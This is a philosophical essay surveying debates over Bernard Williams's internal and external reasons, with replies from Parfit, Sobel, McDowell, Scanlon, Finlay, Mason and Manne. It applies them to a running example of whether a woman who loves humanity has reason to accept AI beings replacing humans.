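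Both versions also depend on Williams's reason for correcting beliefs but not motives, which is that everyone who deliberates has an interest in being correctly informed. Sobel objects that Williams gives no argument for this, although Williams demands one from anyone who wants to build in morality. Nor would a universal interest be enough to justify the correction. If everyone who deliberated preferred great works of art to cheap copies, it would not follow that sound deliberation had to take place in front of a masterpiece. Sobel thinks a proposal by Connie Rosati is more promising. On her proposal, the only concerns that can justify a correction are people's concerns about which ways of deliberating have authority for them. Most people want to decide on the basis of true beliefs, but some may also want to decide as a kinder person would. For them, Rosati's proposal would then readmit some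 of the moral considerations that Williams excluded.

### Seeing rightly without deliberating

According to Finlay, McDowell (2012), in *Might there be external reasons?* (first published in 1995), replies to Williams by suggesting that a person might become rational, or virtuous, through a conversion rather than through sound reasoning. This challenges step 5, which combines the claim that Owen would come to think about the matter correctly with the claim that correct deliberation would get him there. An externalist can maintain the first claim and give up the second.

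A good upbringing is the more familiar example of such a change. It affects what children notice and care about long before they can argue about those things. Someone who grows up with a difficult kind of music hears patterns where a newcomer hears noise, and no argument from the newcomer's existing tastes would let the newcomer hear them. That doesn't show that the trained listener is imagining the patterns. If reasons are like these patterns, a man who torments animals may have a reason to stop that he would have recognised after a better upbringing, even though no deliberation from his present S would reveal it.

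Elijah Millgram makes the related suggestion that, just as new experiences can give us evidence for beliefs we had no grounds for before, an unexpected pleasure may reveal a reason that none of our earlier desires or dispositions pointed to. This is less of a problem for Williams, since almost everyone already wants pleasure, and someone who does could deliberate from that desire to the new reason if they knew what the experience would be like.

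In his response to McDowell, Williams agreed that he had been wrong to make "irrational" the crucial word, so externalists need not accuse Owen of irrationality. He kept the rest of his argument for two reasons. First, he thought a statement about what someone has reason to do should "say something special" about that person, and not just apply a general judgement to them. Second, he argued that what a fully virtuous person would do may be no guide for the rest of us, because our faults give us reasons that a virtuous person lacks. For example, a man who cannot stop after one drink has a reason to stay away from the pub that his more temperate friend does not have.

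The point about virtue defeats the simple theory that we have reason to do whatever a virtuous person would do. It does not show that conversions never reveal reasons, and a defender of McDowell could ask what a virtuous person would want the drinker to do. Demanding that a reason reveal something special about the person seems to assume what is in dispute. If an animal's pain is a reason for everybody to stop hurting it, we should not expect the reason to reveal anything special about the man hurting it.

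A harder problem for McDowell is how to tell a conversion that helps someone see correctly from one that merely changes them. After enough family rhetoric, Owen might say that he had finally understood military honour. One person might come to welcome the end of humanity after a stirring talk about worthy successors, and another might come to dread it after having a child. Both would probably say they now saw something they had missed, and we cannot tell from their confidence which of them is right. McDowell has found a real gap in step 5, but filling it with external reasons would require some other standard of seeing correctly.

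### The angry squash player

Williams's point about virtue is an instance of a more general problem called the conditional fallacy. Some theories hold that people have a reason only if it would move them under certain ideal conditions. Such a theory commits the fallacy if it rules out reasons that people have only because those conditions do not hold. The standard example comes from Gary Watson. A squash player has just lost and is so angry that he may smash his opponent's face with his racquet if he crosses the court to shake hands. He therefore has a reason to stay where he is. If he were fully rational, he would not be in this rage, and the danger would give him no motive to stay away. A theory that bases his reasons on what would move him if he were fully rational therefore implies that he has no such reason.

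Williams can probably handle this example. Sound deliberation, as he understands it, corrects a person's beliefs but doesn't change their temper. The player can recognize that he is furious and might hit the man, and since he doesn't want to hurt him, conclude that he had better keep his distance.

Reasons that depend on a person's ignorance are more difficult. Sobel calls a reason *fragile* if a person would lose it by becoming ideally informed. He imagines a distinctive taste that people are glad to have tried once but never want again. Someone who has tried it would advise others to try it. Yet the taste itself never motivates anyone to try it, because newcomers don't know what it is like and everyone else no longer wants it.

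A common repair treats the better-informed self as an advisor rather than an example to copy. We ask what a person would want their actual self to do if they knew more and thought more clearly. A calm version of the squash player would tell him to stay put, and someone who knew the taste would tell the newcomer to try it. Williams was moving in this direction by 2001. Phan (2008), in *Are There Internal Reasons?*, quotes him comparing the internalist's attitude to that of an "imaginative and informed advisor" who takes seriously the words "If I were you".

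Sobel thinks the repair is right but incompatible with internalism. Williams's formula requires a route from a person's S to doing the action themselves, whereas an adviser may recommend something that no version of the person could conclude they should do themselves. By Williams's definition, the resulting reason would be external, even if it existed only because of what the person cared about. Sobel therefore separates internalism from *subjectivism*, the view that a person's motives are what make something a reason for them. Internalism is compatible with a weaker connection, in which motives after sound deliberation are only a sign of what our reasons are and do not make them reasons.

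Sobel's example is less damaging than he thinks. A newcomer who hears that other people were glad to have tried the taste can become curious enough to try it. That is a sound route to trying it, although it relies on other people's reports rather than the taste itself. Matthew Bedke has also asked why a more rational version of me would have any particular wishes about what I do, and this question applies to Sobel's adviser. An adviser who had lost interest in everything I love would be poorly placed to tell me what I have reason to do. Williams's adviser at least begins from what I care about now.

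If Sobel is right, though, the woman could have a reason to accept replacement even if she could never find that reason by deliberating, provided that a better-informed version of her would recommend accepting. Her reason would still depend on what she cares about, so Sobel's view doesn't support the claim that the impartial case gives everyone a reason, whatever they care about.

### What externalists still have to explain

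Williams concluded that external reason claims are "false, or incoherent, or really something else misleadingly expressed". He thought people who make them often hope that the other person would come round after deliberating. He called it "bluff" to suggest that the person is irrational once that hope is gone. His concession to McDowell considerably weakens this charge, since the Wingraves could tell Owen that he is missing something without calling him irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry accepts the charge only against externalists who offer no general account of what can be a reason. Other externalists tie reasons to what is valuable, so we can test their claims about reasons by asking whether the things in question are valuable.

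The argument therefore does not show that external reasons are impossible, but it leaves externalists with a task that Cohon describes well. They have to find considerations that would move any well-informed person who was thinking rationally, whatever that person wanted, and say what mistake a person makes if they know the facts and are still unmoved. In 1986 she knew of nobody who had done this. On McDowell's view, the mistake may be a failure to see something rather than an error in reasoning, but externalists would still have to say what the person has failed to see. Parfit would refuse part of the task, because he thinks the concept of a reason cannot be analysed in other terms. That may excuse him from saying what an external claim means, but not from explaining why it should guide someone it does not move.

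Internalists can more easily explain why particular people have the reasons they do. Ronnie, for example, has a reason to go to the party because he loves dancing. It would be simpler if all reasons worked this way. If an external reason applies to everyone, it seems we can explain it only by the fact that a person is an agent. But cases like Ronnie's do not prove much. Jean Hampton argued that people may have reasons to get what they want only because of a more basic reason to do what one wants, which might itself be external.

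Reasons for belief also make external reasons look less strange. A husband may badly want to believe that his wife is faithful, but if the evidence shows that she is not, he has a reason to believe she is unfaithful, whatever he wants. If some reasons for belief don't depend on desires, perhaps some reasons for action don't either. Internalists can reply that someone without something like a desire for the truth isn't really forming beliefs, or that action, unlike belief, aims at satisfying some desire. The second reply would need a good deal of argument, since an externalist will deny that all action has this aim.

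Internalists, like externalists, have something to explain. Phan asks why the desires I would have if I were better informed should give me reasons, when the desires I would have if I had lived a hundred years earlier do not. I don't actually have either set of desires. Replying that I could be better informed is not enough, because often I could not be, and because the fact that a desire could move me doesn't show that it should.

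Suppose someone tells the woman that the better lives of artificial beings are a reason for her to accept replacement, whatever she cares about. They may mean only that the world would go better if humanity were replaced. She can agree with that and still want humanity to continue. If they mean that she is making a mistake by remaining unmoved, they need to say what the mistake is.

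## Do Parfit's examples show that there are external reasons?

The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit thought that an externalist could simply answer that the woman has a reason and that her mistake is failing to respond to it. He did not try to explain this failure in other terms. Instead, he described people who seem to have a reason to do something even though sound deliberation from what they want would never lead them to do it.

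### Facts that count in favour

On Parfit's view, reasons come from facts about the things we want or might want, not from our wanting them. As Sobel (2011) explains in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, Parfit calls these reasons "object-given". He denies that there are any "subject-given" reasons, which would depend on what would fulfil a person's present desires or aims. If I want to write a letter, I seem to have a reason to look for a pen. Parfit would say that this reason gets its force from whatever makes the letter worth writing. He also accepts that we have reasons to seek experiences we like, so he can say that Ronnie, who loves dancing, has a reason to go to the party because he would enjoy himself. Bradley has no such reason because he wouldn't enjoy himself.

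Parfit also holds that we cannot define the concept of a reason. Defining a reason for an action as a fact that counts in favour of it would be circular, because "counts in favour of" means roughly "gives a reason for". In *Normativity*, Parfit compares the concept with those of time and possibility, which we understand but cannot explain in other terms. To grasp what a reason is, we have to think about clear examples, such as a person in a burning building who can survive only by jumping. Parfit calls his position non-reductive normative realism. On this view, claims about reasons can be true, and their truth does not consist in facts about what would motivate anyone.

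A story about the philosopher R. M. Hare shows what Parfit thinks other views leave out. A young Swiss guest of Hare's read a book by Camus and decided in despair that nothing matters. Hare told him that the word "matters" expresses somebody's concern, and asked whose concern the guest was expressing. The guest was concerned about many things, so he could not sincerely say that nothing mattered, and he ate a hearty breakfast the next morning. Parfit thinks Hare missed a sense of the word. The guest could have kept caring about his friends and his breakfast while wondering whether any of it was worth caring about.

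In *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, Michael Smith doubts that the concept of a reason is indefinable. He begins with reasons for belief, which look easy to define. Fingerprints on a gun are a reason to believe that a certain person held it because they are evidence that the person did. Unless the word "reason" covers unrelated things, as the phrase "a number or a dog" does, we should expect to be able to define reasons for desires and actions too. Smith takes up Judith Jarvis Thomson's proposal that a reason for an attitude is evidence that the attitude is correct. A belief is correct if it is true, trust is correct if the person is trustworthy, and a desire is correct if its object is desirable.

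This is a definition, but Parfit could reply that it is circular, because "desirable" means "such that we have reason to want it". Smith would need to define desirability without mentioning reasons. Even if he did, Parfit's examples might still show that people have reasons they could not reach from their own motives.

### Agony that has not happened yet

Parfit's favourite example is a person who knows that some event would cause them a period of agony in the future. They have deliberated ideally about this and still have no desire to avoid it. Nor would avoiding it serve anything else they want. Sobel calls the argument based on this example the Agony Argument:

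1. Everyone has a reason now to avoid their own future agony.
2. If all reasons depended on people's present desires, or on the desires they would have after ideal deliberation, this person would have no such reason.
3. So not all reasons depend on such desires.

An internalist must apparently reject premise 1 and say that the person has no reason even to step out of the way. Parfit finds this incredible, because he thinks it is undeniable that what agony is like gives people a reason to want not to suffer it. Sobel points out that this is a better example for an externalist than a cruel man who has no wish to be kind. Many philosophers accept that the cruel man may have no reason to change, but it is much harder to accept that future agony gives people reasons only if they care about it in advance.

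The agony has to be in the future because Parfit thinks that a sensation is agony only if the person having it strongly dislikes it. Anyone in agony now therefore has an attitude against it, and an internalist can say that this gives them a reason to make it stop. But I can know that I will hate something next year without minding about it today, just as some people who believe in hell take little trouble to avoid it.

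Sobel defends desire-based theories by adding what he calls the Reasons Transfer Principle. Under this principle, if a person will later have a reason to get something, they have a reason now to help bring it about. When the agony comes, the person will hate it and so have a reason to end it. They therefore have a reason now to prevent it.

Parfit also objects that disliking a sensation is different from desiring something. We can desire something in the future, and a desire can be fulfilled, whereas we can dislike only what we are feeling now. Sobel replies that both are attitudes for or against something, and that a theory that derives reasons from such attitudes can naturally include both.

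Sobel argues that his transfer principle does not introduce an external reason to care about one's future, because it does not tell people what to care about. It gives guidance only if a person cares about something at some point in their life, and then it serves that concern, whatever it is. A principle that everyone has a reason to help people in distress would be very different, because helping need not serve any concern of the helper. Parfit might still object that a rule of deliberation should not dictate what people want at the end of it. But as Sobel says, desire-based theories already do this when they require consistent preferences, for example by requiring someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water to prefer tea to water. If Parfit insisted that a theory with the transfer principle was no longer "subjectivist", Sobel would give up the label.

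This is a good defence of desire-based theories in general, but Williams can't easily use it, because he does not include concern for one's own future in sound deliberation. He could say that the person in the example is extremely unusual, since vividly imagining agony would move almost anyone, and he counts imagination as part of deliberation. But Parfit stipulates that this person remains unmoved. Williams then has to say that the person has no reason to avoid the agony, which is a real weakness of his view.

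The transfer principle also seems to give the wrong result in some cases. If a man knows that he will become vicious and want to torture people, it is hard to believe that he now has a reason to help his later self do it. Sobel finds such cases difficult and sets them aside. A similar problem would arise if the woman who loves humanity expected that in ten years a clever campaign would change her values and make her want AI to replace us. Without some exception, the principle might imply that she already has a reason to help AI replace us.

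### Agony on Tuesdays

Parfit's second example is a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except for those that will come on a Tuesday. In an interview, Parfit (1995) says that this man would choose great agony on Tuesday of next week over a mild pain on the Monday or Wednesday. The man need not be mistaken about any ordinary fact, such as how much the agony will hurt.

If his indifference would survive sound deliberation and he has no other motive to choose the mild pain, an internalist must conclude that he has no reason to choose it. Parfit thinks the man's attitude is "quite irrational". He thinks the man has a reason not to prefer the agony, since it will be much worse, and no reason to prefer it because it will come on a Tuesday. He compares this attitude with our common habit of caring more about near pains than distant ones, but finds the man's attitude more obviously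 arbitrary.

This man already wants to avoid pain on six days of the week, so an internalist seems to have more desires to appeal to than in the first example. Michael Smith argues that the man's desires would be more coherent and unified if he also wanted to avoid pain on Tuesdays. Ideal deliberation might therefore lead him to drop the exception, even if there are no external reasons.

Parfit replies that Smith needs to explain why the exception is arbitrary. Most of us care less about milder pains, and nobody calls that arbitrary. According to Parfit, the difference is that a pain's mildness is a reason to care less about it, while the day of the week is not. If so, anyone who calls the man's preference arbitrary is relying on the sort of reason that a desire-based theory denies. This seems right as a reply to Smith, but Sobel does not need to call anything arbitrary. On his principle,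 the man has a reason to avoid Tuesday's agony simply because he will hate it on Tuesday.

Sharon Street goes further and defends the man in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Her subtitle refers to "ideally coherent eccentrics", people whose values are very strange but fit together, and to "the contingency of what matters". According to the blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she considers two ways of filling in the story. In one, the man is indifferent only to *future* Tuesdays. When Tuesday begins at midnight, his preferences change, and he regrets having scheduled an agonising operation for that day. Street says that he is then effectively at war with himself, because his earlier self has arranged for his Tuesday self to suffer. That makes the example look more like a conflict between two people than a simple failure to respond to a reason.

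In the other version, the man remains indifferent when Tuesday comes. But on Parfit's own account, a sensation that nobody dislikes is not agony. If the man doesn't mind what he feels on Tuesdays, he is very odd, but it's no longer obvious that he has chosen badly.

Street's distinction weakens the example, which is persuasive partly because we don't ask what Tuesday will be like. A defender of Parfit could describe a third man, who is in agony and hates every minute of the operation but still thinks he was right to choose Tuesday. Street could say that his values are coherent and that he has made no mistake. Most people would probably still think he had a good reason to choose the mild pain, and pointing out that his values are coherent does little to change that.

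### The medicine

The third example is Williams's own. A man needs medicine, but no deliberation would lead him to care about his health. Parfit adds that the man is fully informed and deliberates in a procedurally rational way, for example by imagining the outcomes fully and avoiding wishful thinking. We can suppose that he will die without the medicine.

Parfit thinks that this man ought rationally to take the medicine, because he has reasons to *care* about his future. His failure to care cannot cancel those reasons, just as a juror's refusal to believe the evidence does not stop it from being evidence. Williams thinks the man's lack of concern shows that he has no reason to take the medicine, while Parfit thinks the lack of concern is itself the mistake.

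This example is harder for Sobel than the other two. In the agony cases, a later self will hate the pain unless the person acts now, and the transfer principle gives that later self's reasons some weight. If the man refuses the medicine and dies, no later self will regret it. He would be glad of the extra years only if he took the medicine. Sobel's principle, as he states it, covers reasons a person *will* have, so Sobel would have to extend it to reasons the man would have if he survived.

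However, people's judgements about survival vary more than their judgements about agony. If an old woman feels that her life is complete and calmly refuses treatment, many people would not think she was overlooking a reason. The example is most convincing when the man is young and the years he would lose would be happy.

Parfit also argues that tying reasons to motives can imply that people have reasons they plainly lack. The philosopher W. D. Falk held, roughly, that people ought to do whatever they would be irresistibly moved to do after reviewing the facts. Parfit imagines that reviewing the facts leaves him with an irresistible impulse to eat light bulbs or leap over a precipice. On Falk's view, he would be rationally obliged to act on that impulse. This example does not refute Williams's official formula, which gives only a necessary condition for having a reason.

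### What would external reasons do?

Williams replies to examples like these by asking what we gain from saying that the person has a reason. We can already say that the man would take the medicine if he were prudent, or that it would be better if he took it. Williams also wonders what "leverage" external reasons would give morality over someone like a fanatical Nazi: "what would these external reasons do to these people"?

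Parfit answers that we make claims about reasons to say what is true, not to influence people. We could just as well ask what the wrongness of the Nazis' acts did to the Nazis. Perhaps it did nothing, but they still acted wrongly. Parfit thinks Williams assumes that a claim about reasons must either move people or merely classify them, for example as vile or imprudent. But a claim that people *should* act differently could do neither and still be true. Parfit does think Williams is realistic to reject many philosophers' hope of finding moral arguments that nobody could understand without being moved.

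Parfit is right that a claim can be true without influencing anyone. But Finlay (2006) develops a better version of Williams's question in *The Reasons That Matter*. He imagines Annie, who wants to jump off a cliff whenever she thinks of horses. The thought moves her, but it is no reason to jump. So a reason is more than something that happens to move us, and a theory of reasons should explain why we ought to be guided by them. Internalists can say that a reason connects with something the person already cares about. Externalists who think a reason is an indefinable property with no such connection need another explanation of why anyone should be guided by it.

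Parfit would say that it makes no sense to ask why we should do what we have most reason to do, because that is asking for reasons we already have. Finlay thinks the question is reasonable when someone asks it about Parfit's indefinable property. Because the question seems to make sense, he sees evidence that Parfit's account of reasons is wrong.

### One word, two concepts

Parfit suspects that he and Williams mean different things by "reason", and that Williams may accept what Parfit calls Analytical Internalism. On this view, "He has a reason to take the medicine" *means* something like "If he deliberated rationally on the facts, he would be motivated to take it." It would then be a contradiction to say that the man has a reason even though no such deliberation would move him, which would help explain why Williams found such claims obscure. An internalist who thought that the two sentences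 had different meanings could understand Parfit's claim and still think it false.

Parfit finds Williams's concept too weak. Williams wrote that when we say what someone would be disposed to do if he knew a certain fact, we correct or add to his beliefs, and that this is "already enough" to make the claim normative. Parfit thinks the claim is only psychological, because it leaves open whether the person should do what he would be moved to do.

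In *Reading Parfit*, Kirchin (2017) sets out Parfit's more general argument against desire-based theories. Suppose that "what we have most reason to do" just means "what would best fulfil our informed desires". Then the theory that we have most reason to do what would best fulfil our informed desires amounts only to the claim that what would best fulfil them would best fulfil them. To avoid this "concealed tautology", defenders of the theory must use "reason" in a fully normative sense. But they are then making a substantial claim about what people should do, and examples like the Agony Argument count against it.

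If Parfit is right that there are two concepts, however, his examples do not refute Williams, because the man may have a reason to take the medicine in Parfit's sense and none in Williams's. The examples count against Williams only if he was making a claim about reasons in Parfit's sense, as Scanlon thought he was. Otherwise the disagreement is about which concept people should use when they decide what to do. Parfit's concept has the advantage that it seems to be the one we use when we ask whether anything is worth wanting, but Williams's is easier to adopt in one respect, since we can say what it is.

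### Reasons that exist but do not matter

Finlay takes a position between the two. He thinks both philosophers overlook the difference between a fact that counts in favour of an action and a fact that *matters*.

In Finlay's account, a fact is a reason to do something, relative to some end, if it explains why doing it would help to bring about that end. If a move protects my queen, that is a chess reason to make it. Etiquette gives people reasons to use the right fork, and the code of the Mafia gives a gangster a reason to kill when his godfather orders it. We usually leave the end unstated because it is clear from the conversation. External reasons are therefore common and not mysterious, and to this extent Finlay agrees with Parfit. The man who needs medicine, for example, has a reason to take it, relative to the end of his own well-being, even if he does not care about that end.

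But Finlay agrees with Williams that a reason matters to a person only if they care about the end. The reason can still matter to somebody else. If a man in despair over a lost love has stopped caring about his own well-being, his prudential reasons to stay alive don't matter to him, but they matter a great deal to the friend who reminds him of them. Similarly, a monster's moral reasons matter to us even if they don't matter to him, which is why it sounds wrong to say that he is ignoring nothing important.

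An obvious objection is that this account implies far too many reasons. Relative to a sadist's ends, the suffering caused by the Holocaust would be a reason for it. Finlay accepts that this is true once we spell out the end. He thinks we refuse to say it because calling something a reason without naming an end normally suggests that we share the end, or at least do not object to it. This explains why we would not *say* such a thing, but some readers will feel that the suffering was not a reason for the Holocaust in any sense.

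Finlay sketches his view of what it is for something to matter without arguing for it in detail. Parfit would say that the person facing agony has a reason that matters *for them*, whether they care or not. Finlay suspects that people who say such things about morality hope to persuade every villain, or at least to show that every villain has missed an important truth. Parfit keeps only the second hope, which does not look foolish in the agony case, because the person who is indifferent now will later suffer the agony.

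If Finlay is right, a supporter of succession can truthfully tell the woman that she has a reason to accept replacement, relative to the goal of as much well-being as possible. She can also truthfully reply that the supporter has a reason to oppose it, relative to the goal of humanity's survival. Both claims can be true even if neither person cares about the reason the other cites.

### From my agony to a better universe

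All three of Parfit's examples are about a person's own suffering or survival. Parfit points out that externalists need not think everyone has reason to be moral. Some believe that the only external reasons are about our own well-being, and agree with Williams that people who act wrongly may have no reason to act differently. They can accept everything Parfit says about the three examples and still deny that the woman has any reason to give up humanity for the sake of better lives elsewhere.

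An argument that took her from the examples to replacement would need extra premises:

1. My future agony gives me a reason to prevent it, even if I do not care about it now.
2. It gives me this reason because of what agony is like, and not because it will be *mine*.
3. So anyone's agony gives me a reason to prevent it.
4. If other people's agony gives me reasons whatever I care about, so do good lives, including the lives of beings who will exist only if we create them.
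5. So the good lives that artificial beings could have give me a reason to create them, even if I must give up something I love.

Parfit's examples do not test Premise 2, which makes the reason impartial. In each example, the person who has the reason is also the person who will suffer or die. We could explain the reason by saying that agony is bad, or by saying that *my* agony is bad for *me*. Sobel's transfer principle shows that the second explanation can account for people's reasons to avoid their own future agony without giving them any reason to help a stranger.

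Parfit would accept premise 2, since he thinks that suffering is bad in itself and that we have reason to prevent it if we can. According to Chappell's *Parfit's Ethics*, Parfit had earlier argued that rational egoism, on which reason tells each of us to make our own life go as well as possible, can be attacked from two sides and must give way to a view that is either more objective or more subjective. If this is right, people who accept external reasons only about their own well-being may have trouble defending their position. But they could adopt a more subjective view and accept Williams's verdict on the medicine after all.

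Premise 4 goes further than Parfit's examples, because someone in agony exists and suffers, whereas artificial beings who are never created miss nothing. The medicine example is closer to the case of uncreated beings, since the man's happy years will exist only if he acts, but he is already alive and stands to lose them.

The conclusion also would not settle what the woman should do. In *Conflicting reasons*, Parfit (2016) holds that a person's own interests often give them enough reason to choose an outcome that is worse overall. She can agree that she would have a reason to avoid agony next Tuesday, whatever she wanted, and still ask why the happiness of beings who do not yet exist should give her a reason to let humanity end.

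## What can be said to someone who has no internal reason?

The people in Parfit's examples neglect their own pain or survival, whereas Williams's best-known example is a man who treats his wife badly. Williams imagines telling him that he has a reason to be nicer to her, which is that she is his wife. The man replies that he doesn't care. Other considerations don't move him either, because nothing in his S would lead him by deliberation to treat her better.

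Williams still criticizes a man who has no internal reason to be nicer. He calls him "ungrateful, inconsiderate, hard, sexist, nasty, selfish, brutal" and adds that it would be better if he were nicer, in a passage that Mason (2006) quotes in full in *Aretaic Appraisal and Practical Reasons*. But Williams won't say that the man has a reason to be nicer.

This can sound like letting the man off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why it need not be, by setting out three claims that conflict:

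- Some acts, such as ordering a genocide, are wrong whatever the person wants.
- An act is wrong only if the person has a reason not to do it.
- People have a reason to do something only if their own motives support it.

Philosophers have tried giving up each of these. Philippa Foot gave up the link between wrongness and reasons in 1972. Williams's discussion of the husband suggests the same move, since Williams can condemn the man's conduct as severely as anyone else does.

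### What "cruel" already implies

T. M. Scanlon replied to Williams in an appendix to *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He argues that to call the husband inconsiderate is to fault him for being unmoved by things like his wife's distress. But this is a fault only if her distress is a reason for him to act differently, since nobody is at fault for being unmoved by something irrelevant, such as the number of tiles in the kitchen. Scanlon concludes that Williams's criticisms of the husband already imply that he has such a reason.

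Scanlon also appeals to consistency. If I think my wife's distress is a reason for me to apologise, I think that a fact supports an action in certain circumstances. I must then think the same about anyone else in similar circumstances, including this husband. Scanlon doesn't have to call the husband irrational, because he reserves that word for people who fail to respond as their own judgements about reasons require. The husband never judges that he has a reason to be nicer, so he may be consistent. Williams came to accept that externalists can say this.

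The appeal to consistency is weaker than it looks. Scanlon can agree that Ronnie has a reason to go to a party with dancing and Bradley does not, because loving dancing is part of Ronnie's circumstances. Williams could likewise say that a husband's caring about his wife is part of his circumstances. Scanlon then has to argue that a wife's distress, unlike a dance, gives her husband a reason whether or not he cares. Most people would agree with Scanlon, but the principle that people in like circumstances have like reasons does not establish this.

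Mason gives a similar reply. On her view, having a virtue partly consists in recognising certain reasons, and having the opposite vice partly in failing to. One of her examples is Mr Elliot, an E. M. Forster character who can make people wince by slightly altering his voice, especially if they are simple or poor. When we call him unkind, we mean among other things that he fails to appreciate the reasons against enjoying this skill. Mason agrees with Williams that irrationality is a kind of inconsistency with oneself. Calling people irrational therefore implies that they can see the reason they ignore, whereas calling them unkind implies that there is such a reason but not that they can see it. She thinks Williams conflates the two criticisms, and so moves from the plausible claim that the husband is not irrational to the much less plausible claim that he has no reason to change.

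Mason tests this with a case about belief. Michel, an airport baggage agent, decides at a glance that a traveller's bag is too heavy. He weighs it, sees that it is within the limit, and concludes that the scale is broken. It would be strange to call Michel obstinate and illogical, and to say it would be better if he believed the scale, but to deny that he has any reason to believe it. Williams can avoid saying this, because he thinks everyone who deliberates has an interest in getting the facts right. Mason asks why this interest should matter if it might never affect what Michel thinks. She suggests it matters to Williams because it lets us regard Michel as *capable* of seeing his mistake.

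Mason therefore has to deny that "ought" implies "can", since the husband in her example may have a reason that he is unable to appreciate as he now is. This may be less of a problem than it sounds, because he can still be nicer to his wife, for example by putting down his newspaper and listening, even though he can't do so out of concern for her feelings. Williams would reply that a reason must be something the person could act for, but Sobel has already cast doubt on this premise of Williams's argument from explanation.

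Scanlon and Parfit explain faults of character in terms of reasons. Kate Manne reverses this order. In *Not by Reasons Alone* (2011), she argues that we need ideas such as wickedness to explain which reasons people have. She thinks some people are almost literally deaf to moral instructions, and that this is part of what makes them wicked. She also thinks of moral reasons as the basis for instructions that might be apt, so on her view these people lack moral reasons to change. We can still say that such a man ought to be someone it would make sense to give moral instructions to.

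She then has to say what the husband is missing, if not a reason. She answers that he fails to recognise a relationship. Friendship has rules, for example that friends help one another, and decent people follow these rules without first looking for a reason. Being someone's husband is similar.

Williams, Scanlon, Mason and Manne can all accept that the husband is cruel, that he need not be irrational and that no argument may ever move him. They still disagree about whether his wife's distress gives him a reason to treat her better, or only gives us a reason to wish that he would. This disagreement affects what people can achieve by criticising one another over human replacement. An advocate of replacement might call the woman who loves humanity parochial. If Scanlon is right, the word already implies that she is overlooking a reason, so calling her parochial can't be evidence that the reason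 exists. If Williams is right, she might really be parochial and still have no reason to accept replacement.

### Optimism and bluff

Williams calls a claim about someone's reasons an *optimistic internal reason* statement when the speaker hopes that deliberation would lead the person to accept it. For example, a friend may tell the husband that he has a reason to be kinder because the friend suspects he would be ashamed if he could watch himself at dinner. The friend's guess is sincere, though it may be wrong.

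If the friend lost that hope but still told the husband to think harder, the friend would be bluffing. *A short note on reasons* describes why this is tempting. If bad people are choosing against reason, it seems that reason might give the rest of us "a special lever with which to dislodge their vices", but Williams thinks there is no such lever.

Scanlon is not bluffing, because he can say that the husband has a reason without expecting him to listen.

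### How blame can create a reason

Blame seems to show that there are external reasons. The legal philosopher John Gardner quotes Williams's own statement of the difficulty. We may blame a man for neglecting his wife even if he has no motive to care about her. If blaming him implies that he had a reason to act differently, that reason must be external. Williams could avoid this conclusion by saying that we should blame people only when they had an internal reason to act differently. But Ng (2022) points out in *Blame Without Reasons* that this conflicts with our ordinary view of whom we can blame.

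Williams's solution is that blame can be *proleptic*, treating something as already true to help make it true. Parents do this when they thank a child for waiting patiently before the child has managed to. People who don't care about a particular duty often still want others to respect them. If someone whose opinion the husband values blames him, he may begin to pay attention to his wife, and in time her feelings may move him directly. Queloz explains that on this account, which Miranda Fricker has developed, the claim that the husband has a reason may be false when someone makes it and become true as a result. Tsai's *Respect and the Efficacy of Blame* (2017) also connects the effects of blame with people's interest in one another's respect.

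If the husband wants his friend's respect and could keep it by being kinder to his wife, he already has an internal reason to be kinder. But he lacks the reason his friend gives him, which is that she is his wife. Wanting respect may make him behave better in company without making him care about her. It can also be hard to tell whether someone has changed through deliberation or merely given in to pressure.

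Bagley, in *Properly Proleptic Blame*, explains the mechanism differently. A person deliberating soundly from the same attitudes may be able to reach different conclusions about how much weight to give a consideration. It may then be indeterminate how strong a reason that consideration is for them. This describes many husbands better than Williams's example does. A man may care about both his marriage and his work without having settled how much each matters. Someone who blames him for missing an anniversary need not be saying anything false about his reasons, and may help him settle this.

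None of this helps with someone who doesn't want the respect of the people blaming him. Williams wrote in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* that some of the most monstrous acts lie "beyond ordinary blame", but he still described them as violations of basic human rights. We can protect ourselves from the people who commit them without first showing that they had a reason to stop.

### Reasoning with people

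In later work, Manne defends internalism by asking what it is to reason *with* someone. She starts from P. F. Strawson's distinction between two attitudes to other people. We usually treat them as people to talk to, argue with and resent, but we sometimes treat a person as someone to manage or avoid, as we might a violent drunk.

1. Reasoning with someone about what to do belongs to the first attitude.
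2. A reason for someone to do something is a consideration that an ideal adviser could aptly offer them in a conversation of this kind.
3. If the adviser knows that the person would not want to do it even after they had talked it through exhaustively, urging them to do it is no longer reasoning with them.
4. So a consideration is a reason for someone only if they could come to want to act on it through such a conversation.

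Manne doesn't rely on Williams's argument from explanation, which she finds opaque. Different people may need different advisers, since some listen best to someone with similar failings. She also warns that it is hard to know when there is no point in reasoning with someone any further. People may take in more than they show, or remember the advice years later, so we should often assume that we can reason with them until we are nearly certain that we can't.

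Step 2 is the most doubtful. A consideration can count in favour of an action even if it is useless or disrespectful to keep mentioning it. Scanlon or Parfit could also idealise the listener rather than the adviser, and say that reasons are what would persuade someone who responded to reasons properly. And people discuss one another's reasons without meaning to advise anyone. The wife and her sister might discuss what the husband has reason to do after both have given up speaking to him. Manne notices that the wife never speaks in Williams's story, which reads like a conversation between two men. If we imagined the wife describing her marriage, we might find it harder to believe that her distress gives her husband no reason.

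In her earlier thesis, Manne proposed a compromise between internalism and the view that reasons come from objective values, in which values provide the reasons but a person's desires can veto them. In one of her examples, Van Gogh writes to an advice columnist that he cares about painting and not at all about his own comfort. If he means it, his discomfort may not be a reason for him to stop painting.

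This proposal would let the woman agree that artificial beings' lives would be as good as the advocate says, and still deny that this gives her a reason to accept replacement, because she has no desire for it. But the husband could deny on the same grounds that his wife's distress gives him a reason to act differently. Anyone who finds that intolerable would have to explain why the cases differ before using the proposal to defend the woman.

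### Who is bluffing about replacement?

Suppose an advocate of replacement tells the woman that she has a reason to welcome it. He may think she would begin to care about artificial minds if she pictured their lives more clearly. In that case his claim is optimistic, and he should help her picture them. But suppose she has already done this carefully, and he knows that nothing she cares about would lead her to welcome replacement. He is bluffing if he still suggests that she would agree if she thought harder. If he means instead that she has an external reason, he isn't bluffing, but he needs to explain what mistake she is making.

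An advocate of human replacement might try blaming someone who has no internal reason to accept it, as Larry Page did if he really called Elon Musk a "specieist". On Williams's account, this could have given Musk a new motive if he wanted Page to see him as impartial, but it does not seem to have worked.

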